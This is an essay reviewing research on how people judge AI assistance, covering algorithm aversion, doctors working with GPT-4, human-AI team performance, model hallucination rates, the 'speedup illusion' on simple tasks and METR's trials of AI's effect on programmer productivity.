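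Delegation by the AI works only if the AI can identify the tasks it is likely to get wrong. An image classifier gives each answer a confidence score that tracks fairly well how likely the answer is to be correct. Chat assistants vary a great deal in whether they flag questions they can't answer, so delegation would suit some much better than others.

### Turning down help that would have worked

Long before chatbots, psychologists noticed that people often reject useful advice from statistical models. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper of the same name. Their participants saw a model, a person or both make forecasts, for example about how well business students would do, and then chose which forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it forecast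 more accurately than the person. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a model's.

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. It disappeared among people who made forecasts for a living, who gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

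The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because people in the first set of experiments had seen the algorithm fail, while those in the second mostly hadn't. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with language models. A BERT model predicted that people would change their expectations after 46% of wrong answers but only 32% of right ones.

It can be rational to react more strongly to an AI's errors than to its successes. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI is strong at some kind of task, getting 90% right, and a 20% chance that it is weak, getting 40% right. She should expect it to succeed 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one right answer should raise her estimate to 85%, while one wrong answer should lower it to 60%. The wrong answer changes her estimate more because she already expected a right one. But some of Dietvorst's participants went further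 than this, still betting on the person after watching the model do better overall.

Experts with their own opinions are probably the most likely not to use good advice, and the most discussed example involves doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with their usual reference sources, either alone or together with GPT-4. Graders scored the doctors' final diagnoses and their reasoning, including how they weighed the evidence and what they would do next. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave the cases directly to GPT-4, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, although with so few cases the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

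On these cases, doctors with GPT-4 would probably have scored higher by handing in its analysis unchanged. This counts as under-reliance, but the doctors may not have distrusted GPT-4. The researchers had given it a careful prompt containing the whole case, while the doctors had no training in using it and could ask whatever they liked. Someone who uses a language model as a search engine, asking short questions about a symptom or a drug, never sees the analysis that would have helped. The written cases also favoured the AI, because somebody had already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include.

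In a second trial by many of the same researchers, doctors made better use of the AI's help. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, for instance whether to treat or to test further. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

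In principle, people should be able to add something to what AI does. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than people alone or AI alone, because people and AI make systematically different mistakes that partly cancel out. The researchers combined diagnoses that people and models had made separately, so the task was easier than the one Goh's doctors faced, because no doctor had to decide when to trust the AI.

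In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. They used 106 experiments from many fields that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But across 370 comparisons, they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Malone told MIT Sloan that "many people would have assumed the combination would be quite a bit better."

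The average combines gains and losses. When the AI was better than the person, the two together scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone, but when the person was better, they scored 0.46 above the person alone.

If people follow a better AI only part of the time, and choose when to do so no better than chance, they will do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which explains the loss. To gain from a weaker AI, people must follow its advice at the right times, because following it at random wouldn't improve on their own performance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is right about it. If so, people are worst at judging AI on the tasks they do poorly, where they most need its help.

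Some people may have overridden the AI on the wrong occasions rather than too often, so the loss isn't necessarily due to algorithm aversion. Most of the experiments involved decisions with a fixed set of answers, using AI systems from before mid-2023. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something, such as a text or an image. In those, the pairs did slightly better than the best member alone, though not by enough to rule out chance. A user can keep the good paragraphs of a draft and rewrite the others, which isn't possible with a yes/no recommendation.

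### How long a belief about AI stays true

A user whose opinion of AI was accurate a year ago probably has an inaccurate one now. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measured how often judges rated the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, so a user who thought AI couldn't do this sort of work would have been right about 39 projects out of 40. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was meeting it on 41.3% (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

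When success was that rare, a freelancer could answer "no" for every project and nearly always be right. The rise to 41.3% has made her judgement both harder and more valuable, because neither "yes" nor "no" works as a rule and she has to judge each project separately.

She also has to know which model she is using. In the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scores 21.3% on the same index, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 20.8%. The ranking of the models also changes with the task. Fable 5.2 scores higher than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one programming test (49.1% to 41.1%) but lower on a test of business workflows (51.4% to 53.9%).

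Models also differ in what they do when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures this with difficult factual questions. At launch, its test had 6,000 questions across 42 topics and penalised wrong answers so that a model couldn't gain by always guessing (Artificial Analysis, 2025). To calculate a model's "hallucination rate", the firm takes the questions the model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

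Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The published scores allow a rough estimate of what users of three of these models would see. The 65% figure for Opus 5.5 is derived from its overall score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, when it answers |
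|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers of the three models, but also the most wrong ones. A user used to Argon learns, correctly, that when it answers, it is almost certainly right. If she then trusts Opus 5.5 as much, she will accept a wrong answer about one time in five on questions this hard. Someone switching from Opus 5.5 to Argon may see it decline half her questions and conclude that it is a weak model, even though its answers are the most reliable of the three.

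Which model is better depends on what the user does with the answers. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Carbon is better. If the user checks everything, wrong answers do little harm, and Opus 5.5 is more useful because it gets more right. The two are equally useful when a wrong answer does a little under 60% as much harm as a right one does good. Everyday questions are easier than these, so all the models should make fewer mistakes in normal use.

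Switching to a new version of the same product can be just as misleading. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 51%. A user who had learned to distrust every factual claim from the older model could reasonably have trusted the new one a little more. Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it was more capable overall than the model it replaced.

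## Can people predict how much time and effort AI will save on simple tasks?

On many everyday tasks, the person and the AI would both get the right answer, so the choice between them comes down to time and effort. For example, someone adding up seven numbers can do it herself or type a request into a chatbot. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, use the term "speedup illusion" for the belief that AI will save more time than it does. The same team, most of them at Stanford University, ran three further studies in 2026, registering their plans in advance. These studies had 2,691 American participants in total, counting twice the 307 people who took part in both halves of the second study.

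All three studies used the same 24 tasks, none of which should take more than five minutes. There were twelve kinds of task, each with an easy and a difficult version. For example, participants had to name one or five Olympic medallists, add two or seven numbers, or review a water bottle in one or five sentences.

### Using AI more often than people say they would

In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each on a page with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o just below the answer box. They could use it or ignore it. A separate group only read the tasks and said whether they would rather do each one alone or with AI. This group chose AI for 33% of the tasks, but the people who did the tasks used it on 47%. On the easy versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. Almost nobody said they would want AI to work out what day it will be two days after Monday, yet more than a fifth of participants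 used it for that.

The gap remained when the researchers left out the participants who used AI for all four tasks (about 18%) and those who never used it (21%), so it wasn't due to just a few enthusiasts.

The researchers conclude that people don't realise how often they use AI, but their comparison doesn't establish this. They asked the first group what it would prefer to do, not what it expected to do. They also counted anyone who sent the chatbot even one message as having used AI. This includes a participant who worked out the answer and then asked the chatbot to confirm it, although she could honestly have said that she would do the task alone. The chatbot was also prominent on the page. "I used AI because it was there," explained one person in the third study, which had a similar page.

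### Forecasts of time and effort

For the second study, the researchers asked 600 people to predict how much time and effort the tasks would take them. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, either alone or with AI, while a hidden timer ran. Those with AI had to send it at least one message before moving on.

Let $t_H$ be the time a task takes a person working alone and $t_A$ the time it takes with AI, and let a hat mark a forecast. The size of the speedup illusion is then the expected saving minus the actual one:

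$$\text{speedup illusion} = (\hat{t}_H - \hat{t}_A) - (t_H - t_A)$$

These were the average times in seconds:

| | Forecast | Actual | Forecast minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 | 93.7 | +5.3 |
| Working with AI | 43.3 | 86.2 | −42.9 |
| Saving from AI | 55.7 | 7.5 | +48.2 |

People expected AI to save them almost a minute per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds. Nearly all of the error came from their forecast of how long the tasks would take with AI, which was half the actual time.

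The researchers define an "offloading illusion" in the same way, with effort $e$ in place of time:

$$\text{offloading illusion} = (\hat{e}_H - \hat{e}_A) - (e_H - e_A)$$

Participants rated effort from 1 to 7 on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about how demanding, rushed and stressful a task felt. The average rating was 2.35 for people working alone and 1.76 for people with AI, a saving of 0.59 points. The forecasters had expected a saving of roughly 0.9, so they overestimated it by about 0.3 points. This time they were right on average about the effort with AI, but they expected the tasks to be harder alone than they were.

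AI makes simple tasks feel easier, though not by as much as people expect, and it barely makes them faster. The researchers suspect that people assume a task that takes little effort will also take little time. This is plausible, since time and effort were only weakly correlated (0.26) in Yu and colleagues' data, but nobody has tested it directly. People may instead picture the answer appearing on the screen and forget about the typing and reading.

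The average forecast for working alone was close to the average time, but the researchers did not compare anyone's forecasts with that same person's times, so the results do not show how well individuals predicted. If half the forecasters had said 50 seconds and the other half 148, the average would still have been 99, although hardly anyone would have been close. The averages were also less accurate for some kinds of task, such as short pieces of writing, where people expected to need about 22 seconds more than they did.

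The error about AI is less likely to be an accident of averaging, because it went in the same direction in all four task categories. It ranged from 27 seconds for writing and rewriting to 65 seconds for a group that included summarising a story and giving cooking instructions. It was about as large on easy tasks as on difficult ones.

### Where the time goes

Participants with AI spent an average of 48.7 seconds on prompting and 37.6 seconds on reading the response and turning it into an answer. Prompting alone took longer than the 43.3 seconds forecasters had predicted for the entire task. A faster model would hardly have helped, because the same model took under three seconds to reply in Yu and colleagues' study.

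On easy tasks, people took about 10 seconds longer with AI than without it. A person who can think of an Olympic medallist only has to type the name, but with a chatbot she has to type a question, read the reply and then enter the name anyway. Difficult tasks take much longer to do alone, while a request for five medallists is barely longer than a request for one. AI saved 7.5 seconds overall, so it must have saved around 25 seconds on an average difficult task. Yu and colleagues measured a saving of 26 seconds on their difficult tasks and no clear difference on their easy ones.

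The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Time with AI compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Name the colour you get from white and black | 35 seconds longer |
| Name one Olympic medallist | 31 seconds longer |
| Summarise a 200-word story in one sentence | 37 seconds shorter |
| Give five other words for "enjoy" | 57 seconds shorter |
| Write a five-sentence review of a water bottle | 89 seconds shorter |

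AI saved the most time on answers that were long to write but quick to approve. The slowest cases are partly due to the rule that everyone in the AI group had to send a message. Outside an experiment, few people would ask AI what white and black make if they already knew the answer was grey.

Reading the AI's answer can also slow people down. One task in Yu and colleagues' study was to construct an argument with the same logical form as an example. People expected AI to save them more than two minutes on it, but those with AI took almost two minutes longer than those without. GPT-4o tended to give long answers full of logical symbols, and one participant complained that it was "getting a bit abstruse". Newer models would probably explain this better, so that result may already be out of date, but the time spent on prompting depends less on the model.

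Some participants saved time by pasting the task into the chat instead of describing it in their own words. They took about 66 seconds, compared with 102 for the others, but reported no clear difference in effort. Even those who pasted took 50% longer than the forecasters had expected. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of a chatbot for industrial tasks, also found that people who pasted in the task finished sooner, by about 59 seconds, with a similar workload. In both studies people chose for themselves whether to paste, so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways. The findings are also not entirely consistent, since in Yu and colleagues' study pasting reduced effort slightly and made no clear difference to time.

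### Expecting more from AI than from a person

To check whether people expect any kind of help to save time, the researchers asked some forecasters to imagine getting help from another participant, whom they described as highly intelligent. In Yu and colleagues' version of this comparison, people expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task and the other participant to save 17. They thought AI would speed up 18 of the 24 tasks and the human helper would speed up 5.

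People therefore seem to have high hopes for AI in particular. But none of the participants did the tasks with a human helper, so we don't know whether the 17-second estimate was any more accurate. People have spent a lifetime explaining things to others and waiting for them to finish, which may be why they allow for that time with a person but not with a chatbot.

Just telling people that an AI is helping them can raise their expectations. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants used a mouse to hit targets on a screen, sometimes after being told, falsely, that an AI was helping them. They expected to do better with the supposed AI, but their ratings after the task were no different with or without it.

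### What two tasks with AI do to the next choice

The third study suggests that people who use AI on simple tasks don't soon notice that it isn't saving them much time. The 592 participants began by doing two tasks with AI, doing two tasks alone, or filling in a personality questionnaire. All of them then did two easy tasks with the chatbot available. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Starting alone made no clear difference compared with the questionnaire, so the practice with AI changed people's behaviour.

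Starting with AI also seems to have made participants' beliefs less accurate. In ratings at the end, participants generally agreed, correctly, that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, but those who had started with AI agreed less. Their opinion of how much effort AI saved did not clearly change.

The researchers warn of a feedback loop: people use AI because they overrate its speed, and then overrate it more because they have used it. Their experiment tested at most one cycle of that loop. They measured people's choices immediately after the first two tasks, so the effect could be gone by the next day. They also asked about speed only after people had chosen, so some who picked AI may have answered in a way that justified their choice.

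Habit could explain the change in behaviour without any change in belief, as it did when people kept using reminders because they had started with them. One participant wrote that she had used the chatbot because she was already using it. Practice could also explain the change, since people who have just sent two prompts know how the chat box works and can send a third more quickly. Participants may also assume that they are supposed to continue using AI because researchers have just told them to use it.

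Still, it makes sense that experience didn't correct people's misjudgments. The timer was hidden, and each participant did a given task only once, either with AI or without it. To learn that AI had slowed her down by ten seconds, a participant would have needed to know how long the same task would have taken without it. People who use AI at work usually don't know this either.

Participants who chose AI in the third study took 7 seconds longer than those who didn't and reported slightly more effort. This doesn't show that AI slowed them down, because people were more likely to use it when they found a task difficult. Those who chose it would probably have been slower than the others even without it.

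### Good reasons to use AI when it isn't faster

The researchers describe much of this AI use as inefficient, but that depends on what people wanted from it. Many participants mentioned speed when explaining their choices, and those who picked AI on an easy task for that reason were mostly mistaken. Others wanted to make less effort, and AI did reduce effort on 17 of the 24 tasks. A tired person may be glad to take ten seconds longer if the task is less effort.

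People seem to make this trade outside experiments as well. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like their own work and one that didn't. People said they could definitely have managed without AI for 42% of the tasks that felt like their own. The figure was 63% for the tasks that didn't, many of which were routine emails, lookups and formatting that people would rather not have had to do. These percentages are rough because only 64 people described a task, and most were heavy AI users whom the researchers reached through their own networks and mailing lists.

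Some participants in the third study used AI to check an answer they already had. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) argues that time saved means little until it is weighed against the errors that get through, and asks how serious an error must be to outweigh the time. The same calculation works here. In the second study, the researchers discarded 4.7% of the answers from people working alone as wrong or careless, and 2.3% of those from people with AI. If the difference is the same on easy tasks, using AI adds ten seconds per task and prevents one bad answer in about every 41 tasks. Using it is then worthwhile if avoiding a bad answer is worth more than 10 × 41 seconds, or about seven minutes. Avoiding a wrong weekday is worth far less than that in an online survey, but could be worth far more when booking a flight.

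The participants were paid to take part in an online study and had little to lose from a mistake, so they had less reason to check for one than most people do at work. How often they used AI is therefore a poor guide to how often other people use it. Their forecasts may be more representative, since being paid to take a survey doesn't obviously make people overlook the time it takes to write a prompt.

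### Longer tasks

AI should save more time on longer tasks, because prompting takes up a smaller share of the total time. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 50 designers and 50 product managers to edit the design of a social media app with or without an AI tool. The task took about 46 minutes. Among those who finished, people with the tool took about 20% less time. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool.

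Most of that gain came from the product managers, who saved time on the simpler edits. The designers saved time only on the hardest of the three edits and showed no clear saving overall. A designer who heard that the tool saves 20% would expect too much from it on simple edits, which she can already do quickly by hand. This resembles the pattern on the 24 short tasks, but Stewart and colleagues did not report asking anyone for a forecast, so we can't tell from their experiment whether people predicted it.

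*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes another experiment, which compared how long students spent studying with how long they thought they had spent. Some students could use ChatGPT. Those without AI spent 32.6 minutes and reported 34.3. Access to AI reduced the actual time by 0.2 minutes and the reported time by 0.5, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. If using AI made time seem to pass much faster, students with access should have reported much less time than they spent. This is weak evidence against the idea that people misjudge AI because time spent using it feels shorter. But the students were estimating how long they had worked, which is easier than estimating how long they would have needed without AI.

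Survey respondents usually have to make that harder estimate. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported that AI had made them three times as fast. Gains reported in surveys tend to be larger than those measured in experiments, but the two usually involve different people and different versions of AI. METR knew of only one study that had measured both believed and actual gains in the same people, its own trial with software developers.

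## Do programmers know when AI makes them faster?

In METR's trial, 16 software developers forecast how long their own tasks would take, timed themselves doing them, and afterwards estimated how much AI had helped (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had about 1.1 million lines of code.

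Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best models available for most of the trial, which ran from February to June 2025. METR paid developers $150 an hour, however quickly they finished.

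The developers completed 136 tasks with access to AI and 110 without it. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results come to:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers expected to save 24 minutes and afterwards believed they had saved 20, but they actually lost 19. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts made even less accurate forecasts, although they had read a detailed description of the trial and would earn more for being accurate.

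A later update by METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 102 to 139 minutes for the measured time. This only just excludes 100 minutes, which would mean no effect, so the trial is fairly weak evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is much stronger evidence that they misjudged AI, because even 102 minutes is well above the 80 they believed. After using AI on about half of their tasks, they had raised their estimate only from 76 to 80, about a tenth of the way to the measured figure.

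### They knew which tasks would take longest

Despite this mistake, the developers had a fairly good idea of which tasks would be long and which would be short. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

They could know this and still be wrong about whether AI speeds them up, because shrinking every forecast by the same proportion doesn't change the correlation. Suppose three tasks would take 50, 100 and 200 minutes without AI, but actually take 60, 119 and 238 minutes with it. If a developer forecasts 38, 76 and 152 minutes with AI, her forecasts correlate almost perfectly with the actual times. But she expects AI to make each task about a quarter shorter, when it makes each one about a fifth longer.

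Most of the developers' error seems to have been about AI rather than the tasks themselves. They forecast an average of 106 minutes for the tasks they did without AI, which took about 101, and 87 minutes for the tasks they did with AI, which took about 136. (The actual times are estimates from the total hours worked and the raw difference of 34% between the two groups. After the researchers corrected for the tasks with AI, which happened to be slightly harder, the measured effect was 19%.) People doing five-minute everyday tasks also forecast well for themselves and badly for AI.

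AI did not slow the developers down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. On other tasks, the less time they expected to save, the more it slowed them down. Their forecasts therefore had some resolution about where AI would help, but were poorly calibrated about how much. Using AI only on the tasks they were most optimistic about might have avoided most of the lost time, although there were too few tasks at each level of expected saving for a precise estimate.

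### What slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and concluded that five probably contributed, including over-optimism about AI. The developers could always choose to work without AI, so anyone who knew it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. In the screen recordings the researchers analysed, developers worked without AI on only about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed.

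AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of code it wrote, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw everything away and did it himself.

The remaining three explanations concern the developers and their projects. The developers knew their code very well, and AI slowed them down more on tasks where they rated themselves as experts or needed little reference material. By contrast, one developer who was using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time estimated that AI saved him three hours. The projects were also very large, and developers said that AI did worse in complicated code, sometimes changing parts unrelated to the task. Finally, much of what the developers knew about their projects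 wasn't written down. One of them knew that an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it, but the AI didn't have that information.

To see where the time went, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and used the 84 hours with reliable data. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for answers and read them, and they also spent slightly more time with no visible activity. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, or 11 minutes of a 119-minute task, and waiting for it took about 4%, or 5 minutes. The slowdown measured from the recordings (25%) closely matched the slowdown calculated from the developers' reported times for the same tasks (24%).

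The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, which counts against some readers' suspicion that the developers were slower because they were inexperienced with the tools. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer said he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including him reduces the speedup among developers with more than 50 hours of experience to roughly zero.

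### Did they trade speed for ease?

Developers may also have accepted a slower pace because working with AI was less tiring. Becker and colleagues list this among the explanations with unclear evidence. One developer said the work felt like less effort, while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so they evidently found some benefit in it.

Developers may have kept using a slow tool because it made their work easier, but that wouldn't explain why they believed it was fast. Someone who knowingly traded time for ease would say afterwards that AI had slowed them down. Ease could still have caused the false belief indirectly, if developers judged how long they had worked by how hard it had felt. That would fit the suspicion, raised about everyday tasks, that people expect easy tasks to take little time. Nobody measured the developers' effort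 on each task, so the trial can't test this explanation.

### Why experience didn't correct them

The developers didn't notice this even though they wrote down how long every task took. Like the people doing everyday tasks, they never did the same task both ways, and each of them completed only about 15 tasks. The trial's range of 102 to 139 minutes was based on 246 tasks. With a sixteenth of the data, the margin of error is about four times as wide (on a logarithmic scale), which gives a range of roughly 64 to 221 minutes. So even a developer who analysed her own records perfectly couldn't have told whether AI was saving her a third of her time or more than doubling it.

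By the same rough calculation, a developer would need about 120 tasks, randomly split between AI and no AI, to detect a saving of 20%. At two hours each, those tasks would take six weeks of full-time work. If AI made her three times as fast, about six tasks would be enough. Programmers should therefore be able to notice very large effects from experience but not moderate ones, and those in the trial were wrong to be so sure of a moderate one.

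An older experiment suggests where such a belief may come from. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Half got GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types, and everyone earned more for finishing sooner. Among the 35 people in each group who completed the task, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, calls this the most-repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers.

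Afterwards, the people who had used Copilot estimated that it had made them 35% more productive. Peng and colleagues conclude that they underestimated it, the opposite of what happened in METR's trial. The evidence for this is weak, because the true reduction could be anywhere from 21% to 89%, a range that includes their estimate. (If 35% more productive means doing 1.35 times as much per hour, it corresponds to 26% less time, which is also within the range.)

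The group without Copilot watched a one-minute video about it and estimated how much it would have helped them. Their average answer was also 35%, so people who had never used the tool gave the same estimate as people who had just used it for an hour. METR's developers also gave almost the same answer before and after their trial. In both experiments, people may have been reporting a general opinion that AI helps a fair amount, which underestimated the benefit for an easy exercise in 2022 and overestimated it for expert work in 2025.

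### What happened with newer tools

METR's first trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measurement of AI. In August 2025 METR started another one, at a time when many developers were moving to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can search a project, edit its files and run tests with little supervision. The METR update of February 2026 reports on 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. In terms of a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

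| | Minutes with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | 119 | 102 to 139 |
| Later trial, original developers | 82 | 62 to 109 |
| Later trial, new developers | 96 | 85 to 109 |

Both of the newer intervals include 100, so on their own they don't establish whether AI saved any time. But METR thinks these figures probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

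In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take her 100 minutes alone. With AI, six of them take 95 minutes and four take 40, an average of 73 minutes, so AI saves her 27% of her time. If she withholds the four tasks that AI helps with most, even a perfectly run trial on the other six would measure a saving of only 5%.

The result also understates the speedup if AI helps the developers who stay away more than it helps those who join. Some participants abandoned tasks after learning that they had to do them without AI. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks make working by hand look faster than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. An agent can work on one task while its user does another, so developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken them.

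This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with most. The early 2025 trial supports that assumption, because the tasks where developers expected the most from AI did go better. But the trial doesn't support their estimates of how large the gain is, so we can't use the withheld tasks to work out how much to correct the result. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its own data very weak evidence of how much more.

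Other methods let people keep using AI, but researchers then have to guess what would have happened without it. A METR (2026) researcher collected 5,305 records of seven colleagues' work with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same results. By this measure, AI made the staff between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks. The person with the highest figure usually had more than two agents running at once.

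When several of the staff estimated their own speedup at the end of a working day, every estimate was lower than the figure from the records. But the language model usually gave longer times than people did when the researcher checked it on 34 examples, so the gap doesn't show that staff underestimated AI. The researcher treats the figures from the records as a rough upper limit.

Counts of finished work also suggest large gains. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with him. Agents may well write longer code for the same purpose. In the early 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could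 use AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

Experiments with agents often don't compare programmers who use AI with programmers who don't. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment on web development, found that people were more productive with an agent that wrote the code than with a chatbot that left the writing to them, but both groups had AI. Experiments inside companies have a different problem, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). In one company's experiment, only 44% of the developers who were given an AI tool had adopted it after 29 weeks, so simply comparing them with the developers who weren't given it measures the effect of offering the tool rather than of using it.

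### Speed is not the same as value

A programmer may be right that AI has made her three times as fast and still produce much less than three times as much value. METR (2026) explains this with an engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests (proposed changes to a program). At first, each document or pull request takes an hour, so she completes four of each. If AI then halves the time for a pull request and she divides her day as before, she completes four documents and eight pull requests.

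How much faster has she become? Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, which makes her 1.33 times as fast. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which makes her 1.5 times as fast. Both answers are correct, but they concern different sets of tasks. To measure value, METR supposes that she needs both kinds of work, so that the value of a day is

$$\text{value} = \sqrt{\text{documents} \times \text{pull requests}}$$

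This rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 1.41 times as much. In general, if a person divides her time in the best possible way,

$$\text{speedup on old tasks} \le \text{gain in value} \le \text{speedup on new tasks}$$

The speedup on old tasks is the lowest of the three because it leaves out what the programmer gains by doing more of the work that AI has made faster. The speedup on new tasks is the highest because it includes every hour that AI saves on work she would not have done by hand. The gaps widen as AI improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the three speedups are 1.67, 2.24 and 3.

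METR calls a task that somebody does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken her days to make herself, when a plain chart would have been nearly as useful. Such tasks seem to be common. In a small sample of one METR employee's work, tasks he wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time saved or replaced. Engineers in the case study *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) also described much of their work with agents as exploring, working with unfamiliar code, or doing tasks they would otherwise have put off.

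The inequality holds only if the engineer knows how much AI speeds up each kind of work. If she wrongly believes that it doubles her speed on one kind, she will do too much of it, and her gain in value can fall below even the speedup on her old tasks. The early 2025 trial gives reason to worry that engineers make this mistake.

The distinction explains part of the disagreement between trials and surveys. METR's trials fixed the tasks in advance, so they measured AI's effect on something closer to old tasks, while people estimating their own speedup tend to think of their current work. The distinction can't explain the developers' mistake in the early 2025 trial, because their beliefs and the measured times concerned the same tasks.

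### What programmers report

The median technical worker in METR's survey estimated that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents estimated, for example, how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, or what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without it. The answers to these two questions should logically match, but they didn't, so the result depends partly on the wording.

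The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. Developers in METR's trial were slower with AI in spring 2025, though they were different people doing unusually difficult work.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew about the trial. METR weakly favours the view that this made their estimates more accurate, but they may also have overcorrected. Another possibility is that AI helps less with their work and that they have less freedom to switch to tasks where it would help more. Without measurements of their work, nobody can tell which group was more accurate. But if knowing about the trial did change their estimates, those estimates reflected more than their own experience of using AI.

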